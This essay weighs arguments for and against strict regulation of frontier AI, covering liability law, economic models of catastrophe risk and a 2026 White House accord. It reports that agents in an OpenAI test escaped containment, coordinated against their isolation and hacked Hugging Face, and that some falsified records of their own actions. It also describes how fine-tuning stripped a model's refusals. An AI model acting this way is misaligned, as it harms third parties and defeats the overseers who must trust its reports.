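Mythos supports the first premise for one kind of harm, because it shows that the danger from cyberattacks can grow sharply from one model to the next. Biological danger may not grow at the same rate, since laboratory work is slow and gives much less immediate feedback than code. Mythos also doesn't show what a superintelligence would do if nobody asked it to attack anything.

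### Harm that cannot be undone

Death is the most obvious irreversible harm, and human extinction is the extreme case. Releasing an open-weight model is a more ordinary example. Arbel and colleagues note that people downloaded BERT, an old and fairly harmless language model, 38 million times in February 2024 alone. If a developer discovered a serious danger in a model that had spread this widely, it could not recall the copies.

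Safeguards on such a model are easy to remove. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model at first refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but it gave advice after the researchers spent about $200 on further training. The advice did not lead to a pandemic, because written instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. A more capable model might help with the harder parts, and by then no one could recall it.

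Caution can do irreversible harm too. If strict rules delay a cure by five years, the deaths it would have prevented in that time are as irreversible as deaths from an accident. Arbel and colleagues answer with the maximin rule, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They add that later generations can always decide to speed up, whereas extinction would be permanent.

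The point about later generations is stronger than the maximin rule, which ignores how likely each outcome is and, taken literally, would forbid anything with the slightest chance of ending the world. The three professors do not think a large AI catastrophe is likely. But the premise doesn't depend on maximin, because it requires only that some mistakes would leave nobody able to correct them, and this is hard to deny.

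The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent problems for now, but also to understand the existential threat as AI moves towards general intelligence. This advice is consistent with the argument, and it stops applying as capability rises.

### Why developers take too much risk

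Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money while people downstream bear the damage, so it dumps too much. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that training and deploying frontier AI likewise creates risks, including catastrophic ones, that developers do not bear. A company that spends an extra six months on safety pays for all of the delay but gets only a small part of the benefit, and competition makes this worse because a less careful rival may take its customers in the meantime.

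A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how such harm can fall on an outsider. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment with the usual safety filters switched off. Its agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED reports that they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions there. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

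METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

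The investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version. METR says it stands by its conclusions and discloses in the text any removal that mattered to them.

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but had to deal with the consequences, which makes them an externality. It is much less clear whether competition caused the incident, because METR studied how the agents behaved and did not examine why OpenAI chose the precautions it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, so it is hard to blame one careless firm. Pressure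 to move fast could explain the pattern, but so could a technical problem that no company yet knows how to solve. If the problem is technical, spending more on safety wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to slow down until somebody solved it.

The break-in is better evidence about stronger systems than Mythos's test scores, because it shows what agents did without being asked. They pursued a goal past the limits of their task, they cooperated on a large scale, and a leading developer failed to contain them. They were trying to do well on a test, and showed no hatred of people or plan to take over anything. The damage stayed small because Hugging Face's defences worked. A system much better at hacking than its victims were at defence might have gone unnoticed. That is an inference, and better training could remove the behaviour before such a system exists.

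Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a model it could have sold, is the best evidence against the premise. No law required the decision, so reputation and conscience evidently had some influence. But a company that is ahead loses less by holding back, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED, which cites the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

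Another objection is that developers don't collect all the benefits of AI either. If a model helps to cure a disease, most of the gain goes to patients, so competition might produce too little AI instead of too much. In reply, Weil proposes paying for such benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits. Letting a company impose risks on strangers is a poor subsidy, because it rewards dangerous projects along with useful ones.

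### What liability can and cannot do

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make the company pay for the damage. A firm that expects to pay will take care without officials telling it how. This incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. Since nobody can collect more than $30,000, that person will treat the accident the same as one that causes $30,000 of damage.

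The effect on safety can be very large. Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and its next model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. With no safety spending, the chance of the catastrophe is 10%, and each further $1 billion of spending cuts that chance by about 63%:

p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x)

Here x is safety spending in billions of dollars and p(x) is the chance of catastrophe. Society wants to minimise the total of safety spending and expected harm, x + 1,000 × p(x). The company can lose only its own $50 billion, so it minimises x + 50 × p(x). Setting the derivative of each expression to zero gives the two answers below.

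| | Best for society | Best for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $4.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss to the company | $0.05 billion | $1 billion |

In this invented example, the company spends $3 billion too little on safety, which leaves the risk twenty times too high. Spending the missing $3 billion would save society $19 billion in expected harm but save the company less than $1 billion, so a company that cares only about money won't do it. If the possible harm rose to $10 trillion, the best level of safety spending for society would be $6.9 billion, but the company would still choose $1.6 billion. A company worth less than $10 billion would spend nothing. The mechanism is Shavell's, and it explains why the problem grows with capability, because once the possible harm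 exceeds a company's assets, further increases don't change its incentives.

Large AI companies can pay for large accidents, but a catastrophe could still exceed their resources. Weil, writing in Noema, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, which would put the harm at $13 trillion, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic could pay.

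The table is based on strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it was careless, reduces the problem because the company can escape liability entirely by taking proper care. Under this rule, with the same figures, a company worth more than about $370 billion would choose the full $4.6 billion of safety spending even though its assets are far below $1 trillion, but the $50 billion company still would not. A negligence rule also requires a court to know what proper care is. Weil warns that in practice the rule would require only well-established safety practices, and nobody has established how to make very capable AI safe.

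Weil nevertheless thinks liability should be the centre of AI policy, and he has the best answer to Shavell's problem. After a near miss, he would make the company pay for the catastrophe it risked, while it still has the money. In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The ordinary damages are $10 million. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The company pays that amount in punitive damages, divided among the 100 victims, so each receives another $20 million.

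American law would have to change a good deal before this could work. Weil's punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary ones, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten times or more would rarely be constitutional. Courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil wants legislatures to settle the rules in advance and would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could not find an insurer, or enough capital to insure itself, could not deploy its system.

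Compulsory insurance would solve much of Shavell's problem. It would also impose control before any harm occurs, because an insurance company would decide whether a release goes ahead. Weil admits that his plan is "a bit of a hybrid". The strongest defence of liability therefore comes close to the conclusion it was meant to rebut, except that private insurers would take the place of a public agency.

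Weil's scheme also depends on near misses happening and being noticed, and he concedes that it works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to give any warning. The Hugging Face case was the kind of modest, visible failure he relies on. But METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. More capable systems may falsify such records more thoroughly, and then courts would learn less from small accidents.

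California is now trying to use existing law in a similar way. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the company misled the public and endangered it by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that it has strengthened its safeguards since July and that California has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

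No court has ruled on these allegations, but the suit shows that the fourth premise is too simple if it treats all litigation as compensation for past damage. A judge who ordered better containment would be preventing future harm, just as a regulator would. But California could sue only because something had gone wrong, and it took four months to do so. At the November doubling rate, time horizons would have more than doubled in that time. A slow court can still deal with a break-in that the victim stopped without help, but it would be no use if the first accident were too severe to recover from.

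### Whether government can do better

None of this proves that government would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost. A market failure is a reason to look for a better arrangement, but regulation may be worse. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) treats both regulation and liability as flawed, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages.

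*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two systems on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For a frontier model, the first factor favors liability, because developers understand their systems better than officials do. The second increasingly favors regulation as the possible harm grows, because developers become less likely to be able to pay for it. The case for regulation therefore strengthens with capability, unless officials fall behind in knowledge just as quickly.

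Weil thinks regulators are at too great a disadvantage because they would have to estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less evidence. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so only a worldwide ban above some level of capability could guarantee safety. He also says American rules almost entirely stifled nuclear power, an industry about as safe as wind and solar. If AI regulation had the same effect, society could lose a great deal for very little benefit.

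Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation should be compared with having almost no rules for AI as a technology, and that from this starting point the first measures could reduce risk without coming close to a ban. This is convincing for measures that cost developers little. KQED reports that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A wider reporting duty would cost a developer very little. Because it would be a transparency rule, the episode supports better disclosure at least as directly as it supports the power to block releases that Amodei proposes.

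Stricter measures need more careful design than the analogy with aircraft suggests. The break-in happened during a test for dangerous capabilities, and one of the models involved had not been released. A law that only required more such tests could lead to more escapes, and a check just before release would have come too late. To prevent a repeat, a government would have to set standards for how developers contain their models during development, and its inspectors would need to understand those models well enough to judge the containment.

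The conclusion also depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which none of the premises mentions. If more capable models were also much better behaved, that probability might fall faster than the possible size of a catastrophe grew, and the expected harm would go down. But OpenAI found, in a report cited in California's complaint, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, developers and officials will both find control harder at the point where, according to the argument, it matters most. A government that waits until then to hire and train inspectors will be unable to enforce its strict rules.

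## The argument for keeping rules light

Most opponents of stricter AI rules doubt that government can reduce the risk of catastrophe without unacceptable drawbacks, though they rarely deny that a catastrophe would be terrible. Some also doubt that more capable AI means much more danger. Opponents rely mainly on five arguments, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

### Permissionless innovation

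Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the position its best-known name in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). The book argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, that society should deal with problems as they appear, and that anyone who wants a restriction should have to justify it. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their product is safe.

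Nobody can list the good uses of a general-purpose technology in advance, so an early rule will block some that its drafters never imagined, and nobody will lobby for those uses because the products don't exist yet. Once a harm has appeared, courts and regulators can respond to what happened instead of guessing. Supporters usually point to the commercial internet. The Clinton administration declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead its development, and American companies went on to dominate it.

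The internet is good evidence that this freedom produces growth, but much weaker evidence that the harms get corrected. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, which removed one of the main ways to correct those harms.

Thierer also makes an exception for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Hardly any software could cause such harm, so the exception has rarely mattered, but a model that could help start a pandemic might qualify. The dispute would then be over what counts as immediate, because people who want rules early fear that once a danger is plainly immediate, it will be too late to legislate.

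In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) fears that US AI rules could become a means of political control, as China's did. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended security assessments to public generative AI in 2023. Regulators then started to withhold approval until a model also met their ideological demands, which turned registration into licensing. A US administration that can block a company's revenue might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would keep the voluntary tests that CAISI already runs before release.

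American courts, unlike Chinese ones, would probably stop the crudest demands of this kind. The worry about leverage is still reasonable, but in June 2026 the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models although no licensing law existed, which suggests that light rules don't remove the government's leverage. A statute with narrow grounds for refusing a license and a right of appeal might protect companies better.

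### What regulators cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns local circumstances no official could learn in time. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. By the same reasoning, an AI agency can't know which uses of a model are worth their risks or which line of research will make models safer. If it prescribes a method, developers will have to keep using whatever looked best when the rule was drafted. SB 1047's computing threshold would have become outdated in this way, since DeepSeek's V3 came close to the leading models while using far less computing power than the threshold.

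Hayek's argument applies less well to frontier models than to a grain market. A few companies have most of the knowledge about how these models behave, and a government can order them to share it. Prices also don't reflect a danger that nobody pays for. The companies themselves often don't know what their models are doing, as when OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. If nobody can predict what a system will do, there is as much reason to doubt the developer's judgment as the regulator's.

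Hayek accepted some regulation. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours were compatible with competition. He objected to officials directing production case by case. A Hayekian could therefore support a general rule that AI agents being tested must not reach outside systems, with each company free to choose how it complies, and still oppose a manual of approved techniques or a licence that depends on an official's discretion. Hayek's objection is good guidance on how to write strict rules, but it does not show that there should be none.

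### Rules that favour incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now known as regulatory capture. Large firms can pay for lobbyists, and agencies depend on those firms for information. Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A reporting and audit programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $100 million.

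The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using an old story about Prohibition in which Baptists supported the alcohol ban out of conviction and bootleggers for profit. He cast sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who ask for licences as the bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a commercial interest. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from different politics. O'Shaughnessy wanted more attention to privacy and civil rights, but warned that requiring a licence to train advanced models would make it hard for small businesses and open-source projects to compete.

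Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides some evidence that regulation can harm competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely.

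Legislators can limit this harm by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California's SB 53 does. The history of American AI bills also only partly fits Stigler's theory. Industry fought the strict bill, SB 1047, and the bills that passed largely required what the leading companies were already doing. If those companies did capture the process, they used their influence to keep rules weak.

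Light rules are also open to regulatory capture. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy. A legislature at least has to debate a bill in public, where a start-up can read it and object.

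### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their argument relies less on distrust of government than other arguments for it do. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have major effects. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species" that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

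The main claim in *AI as Normal Technology* is that advances in AI capability affect society slowly. Narayanan's slides of the same title separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt their habits and organisations to it. That adaptation can take decades. American factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Hospitals and banks adopt AI cautiously for good reasons, which gives society time to notice problems.

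To deal with catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restricting who may build powerful models. Stronger cyber defences help whether an attack comes from a superintelligence or a person. Restrictions could make society more fragile by leaving a few companies in control and fewer outsiders able to study the technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, summarises their policy advice as saying that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal, and that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This advice fits transparency rules better than no rules, because resilience needs information.

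O'Shaughnessy made a related case in 2023, when he called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and warned that the recent trend might not last. The growth of METR's time horizons has since undermined that part of his case, but his point about priorities holds up better. He noted that the voluntary commitments of 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, so companies could promise to be careful with future systems while officials left their current products alone. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, likewise blames talk of rogue minds for misdirecting public concern, but wants more effective regulation of technology, which shows that a sceptic about superintelligence need not favour light rules.

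Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about what happens after an AI capability exists, so rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that normal doesn't mean predictable. They also told readers who had adopted their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the thesis.

They made one easily checked prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. oliviahelens disputed it. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* separately compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question,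 a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025. The prediction still just about holds for teams of professionals, but the limit was supposed to last and now looks temporary.

The evidence on diffusion supports the thesis better. The leading models do poorly on Epoch AI's real work, and OpenAI's agents have trouble with inference code. The thesis predicts such gaps between a capability and a useful product.

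But superintelligence could arrive without much diffusion. An AI company can use its own models for research without persuading cautious hospitals or rebuilding factories. If recursive self-improvement happens, it will start inside such a company, and other businesses could still be working out how to use last year's model. A dangerous accident could also happen before customers use a model, as the incident involving Hugging Face showed.

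Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since addressed such accidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which describes several besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Many AI safety researchers see these events as an alignment crisis and expect it to worsen as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan call their view a middle ground between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

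Both sides can cite the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, which shows resilience. But the 2025 essay's argument relied on familiar controls such as monitoring and limited access rights, and OpenAI's isolation failed. OpenAI may have applied ordinary security badly, in which case better practice would fix the problem, or capable agents may keep finding ways around such controls. The similar incidents at other companies don't show which explanation is right.

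### Delay and the example of nuclear power

Andreessen argued against delaying AI in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was blocked. Opponents of strict rules usually illustrate this argument with nuclear power. Weil, for example, says that American regulation stifled a safe industry.

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while gas causes 2.8 and nuclear power 0.03. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but people dispute Chernobyl's eventual death toll. A 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament predicted 30,000 to 60,000 cancer deaths. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add only about 0.6 per terawatt-hour,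 leaving nuclear power well below both gas and coal.

Estimates of the lives that nuclear power saved, or could have saved, are less certain:

- Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) calculated that it prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.
- Peter Lang (2017) estimated that up to 9.5 million more people would have lived if construction had kept growing as it did before the late 1960s and costs had kept falling.
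- Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's closure of reactors after Fukushima. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including 1,100 deaths from air pollution, and the published version gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

The German study is the most persuasive of these, because a political decision plainly caused the closures and coal replaced much of the lost power. Lang's figure is the least reliable. Lang assumes that an early trend in costs would have continued for decades, and attributes the loss to whatever broke the trend.

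Regulation was only one of nuclear power's problems. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" costs such as supervising labour caused more than half of the rise in the cost of building American plants between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Some of those soft costs may have come from rules that changed during construction, so they are hard to separate from the cost of regulation. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that costs also rose in France, despite strong state support for nuclear power, but by less than in America. Growth in electricity demand had also slowed, and American orders for new plants had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

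Nuclear power also achieved its excellent safety record under heavy regulation, so the record doesn't show that reactors would have been as safe under light rules, just as the safety of airliners doesn't show that inspections are unnecessary. Some of the nuclear rules probably added very little safety at a high cost, which is a good reason to check what each AI rule achieves.

AI also differs from nuclear power in how long a delay might last. A utility that never builds a reactor goes without its power for decades. Under a short testing requirement for AI, people would keep using current models while they waited a few weeks for the next one. A ban, or a licence that officials never grant, would be much more like the nuclear case. Estimates of how much would be lost from a given delay, when the benefits may be enormous, depend on the economic models used.

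### The assumption of limited capability

Critics object that the case for light rules rests on an unstated assumption that AI will never become very powerful. The objection applies to permissionless innovation, which works only if someone can correct mistakes, and to resilience, which works only if defenders can recover. Both are sensible for systems whose worst failure a society could survive. Narayanan and Kapoor state the assumption openly and defend it by arguing that people can keep control of advanced AI. Others take the internet as their model and never discuss a system that could outwit the institutions meant to correct it.

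The objection weakens the other arguments less. Officials may understand a superintelligence even less than they understand today's models, and companies would have far more reason to capture an agency that decided who could build one. Delay would also do more harm if the delayed system could cure more diseases. A defender of light rules can therefore accept that AI may become catastrophically dangerous and still expect government to make matters worse.

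That position is coherent, but its holders would have to explain what else would prevent the catastrophe once they could no longer rely on lawsuits, market pressure or recovery afterwards. The remaining option is the developers' own restraint, which the American government chose to rely on in September 2026.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino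 (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or reaching other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
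3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers address the right problem, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. The first layer applies during training, so in principle it covers the internal models that a check before release would miss.

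The accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord does say, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." On the same day, though, NPR reported that Trump promised not to support calls for guardrails or other restrictions.

The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

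| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent board members review its compliance (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

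The board review is the least binding of these. Under the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies need only "aim to" hold it. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, and the companies will hire them a month before the standards for the controls are due.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership, but Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering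 professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. Six companies should have external auditors about three months after signing, while the only state requirement for such audits, in Illinois, doesn't start until January 2028. The promises may also have slightly more legal force than they appear to, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

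Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Before the pact, he had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI labs need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest.

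Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, shows how this freedom could make the third layer ineffective. The accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but accountants have long known that a client who chooses both the auditor and the questions can usually get a favourable answer.

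The second layer may be weaker still. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had people who could see the danger, but they lacked the power to make anyone listen. Under the accord, a board committee is supposed to provide that power, but if it fails to act, nobody outside the company has the authority to step in.

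## Weighing the benefits of speed against the risk of catastrophe

Supporters of strict rules fear a catastrophe, while those who favor light rules worry about losing the benefits of superintelligence to delay. Economists and philosophers have tried to measure the risk and the lost benefits on one scale, so that a government could work out how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. Their conclusions range from launching superintelligence almost at once to never building it.

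### A break-even rule

A delay is worth its cost when:

(reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × (size of the loss) > benefits forgone

Suppose a government could delay superintelligence by one year. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses the daily figure to show the harm of waiting. Assume, very generously, that superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. To save at least as many lives as it loses, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion), for example from 5% to 4.24%. A three-month delay for testing would have to lower it by about 0.19 points. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a one-year delay would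 have to lower it by only 0.08 points.

If only people alive today count, a one-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million lives on average but loses 62 million. But extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with about 130 million births a year as now, that is 1.3 trillion people. Counting them, the same delay saves 1.3 billion lives on average, about twenty times as many as it loses, so it becomes worthwhile even though the assumptions about AI are unchanged.

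The rule is only as good as its inputs. Three models try to say more about them.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a probability δ that everyone dies:

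consumption per person = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Society should keep going until:

v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and need extra money less. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g / δ is 10, so society should stop when v reaches 10. At a 2% risk the ratio is 5, already below today's v of about 6, so society should never start.

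How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. When γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, becoming 57% richer and accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

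The difference is so large because any γ above 1 puts a ceiling on how good a year of life can be. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling. Even infinite wealth could add only a sixth to the value of that person's life, which doesn't justify much risk of death.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes once, at the start, instead of every year, and AI may also extend lives. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

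| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives matter much more than wealth once γ is 2 or above. Extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so their value isn't capped the way the value of extra wealth is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and γ at 2 should refuse an AI that only makes people rich, but accept one that also doubles their lifespan. Most public argument about the economic benefits of AI is therefore about the less important of these two gains.

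The model's weakest assumption is that the risk is fixed. Jones calls the annual risks "completely made up", which is reasonable in a model meant to show how the parts fit together. The bigger problem for a regulator is that society can only accept the risk or avoid it, and can't reduce it first. Jones acknowledges this, and also that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, a view many people would reject.

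Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, deals with the first problem by letting society buy safety. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. The best level of spending also depends on what the money achieves. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

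Jones's cautious figures are 0.01, 1% and 180 years of consumption, which multiply to 1.8%. This implies spending a little under 2% of national income, without counting future generations. The full model's central estimate is 15.8%, which assumes that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true, and when Jones combines a low risk with ineffective spending, the best amount can be zero.

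Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend the analysis to several ways an AI takeover might go wrong, including extinction long after the takeover. They find that if the risk can't be eliminated, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer to do without AI that could replace all human labour. The result reverses only if there is no ceiling on utility, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

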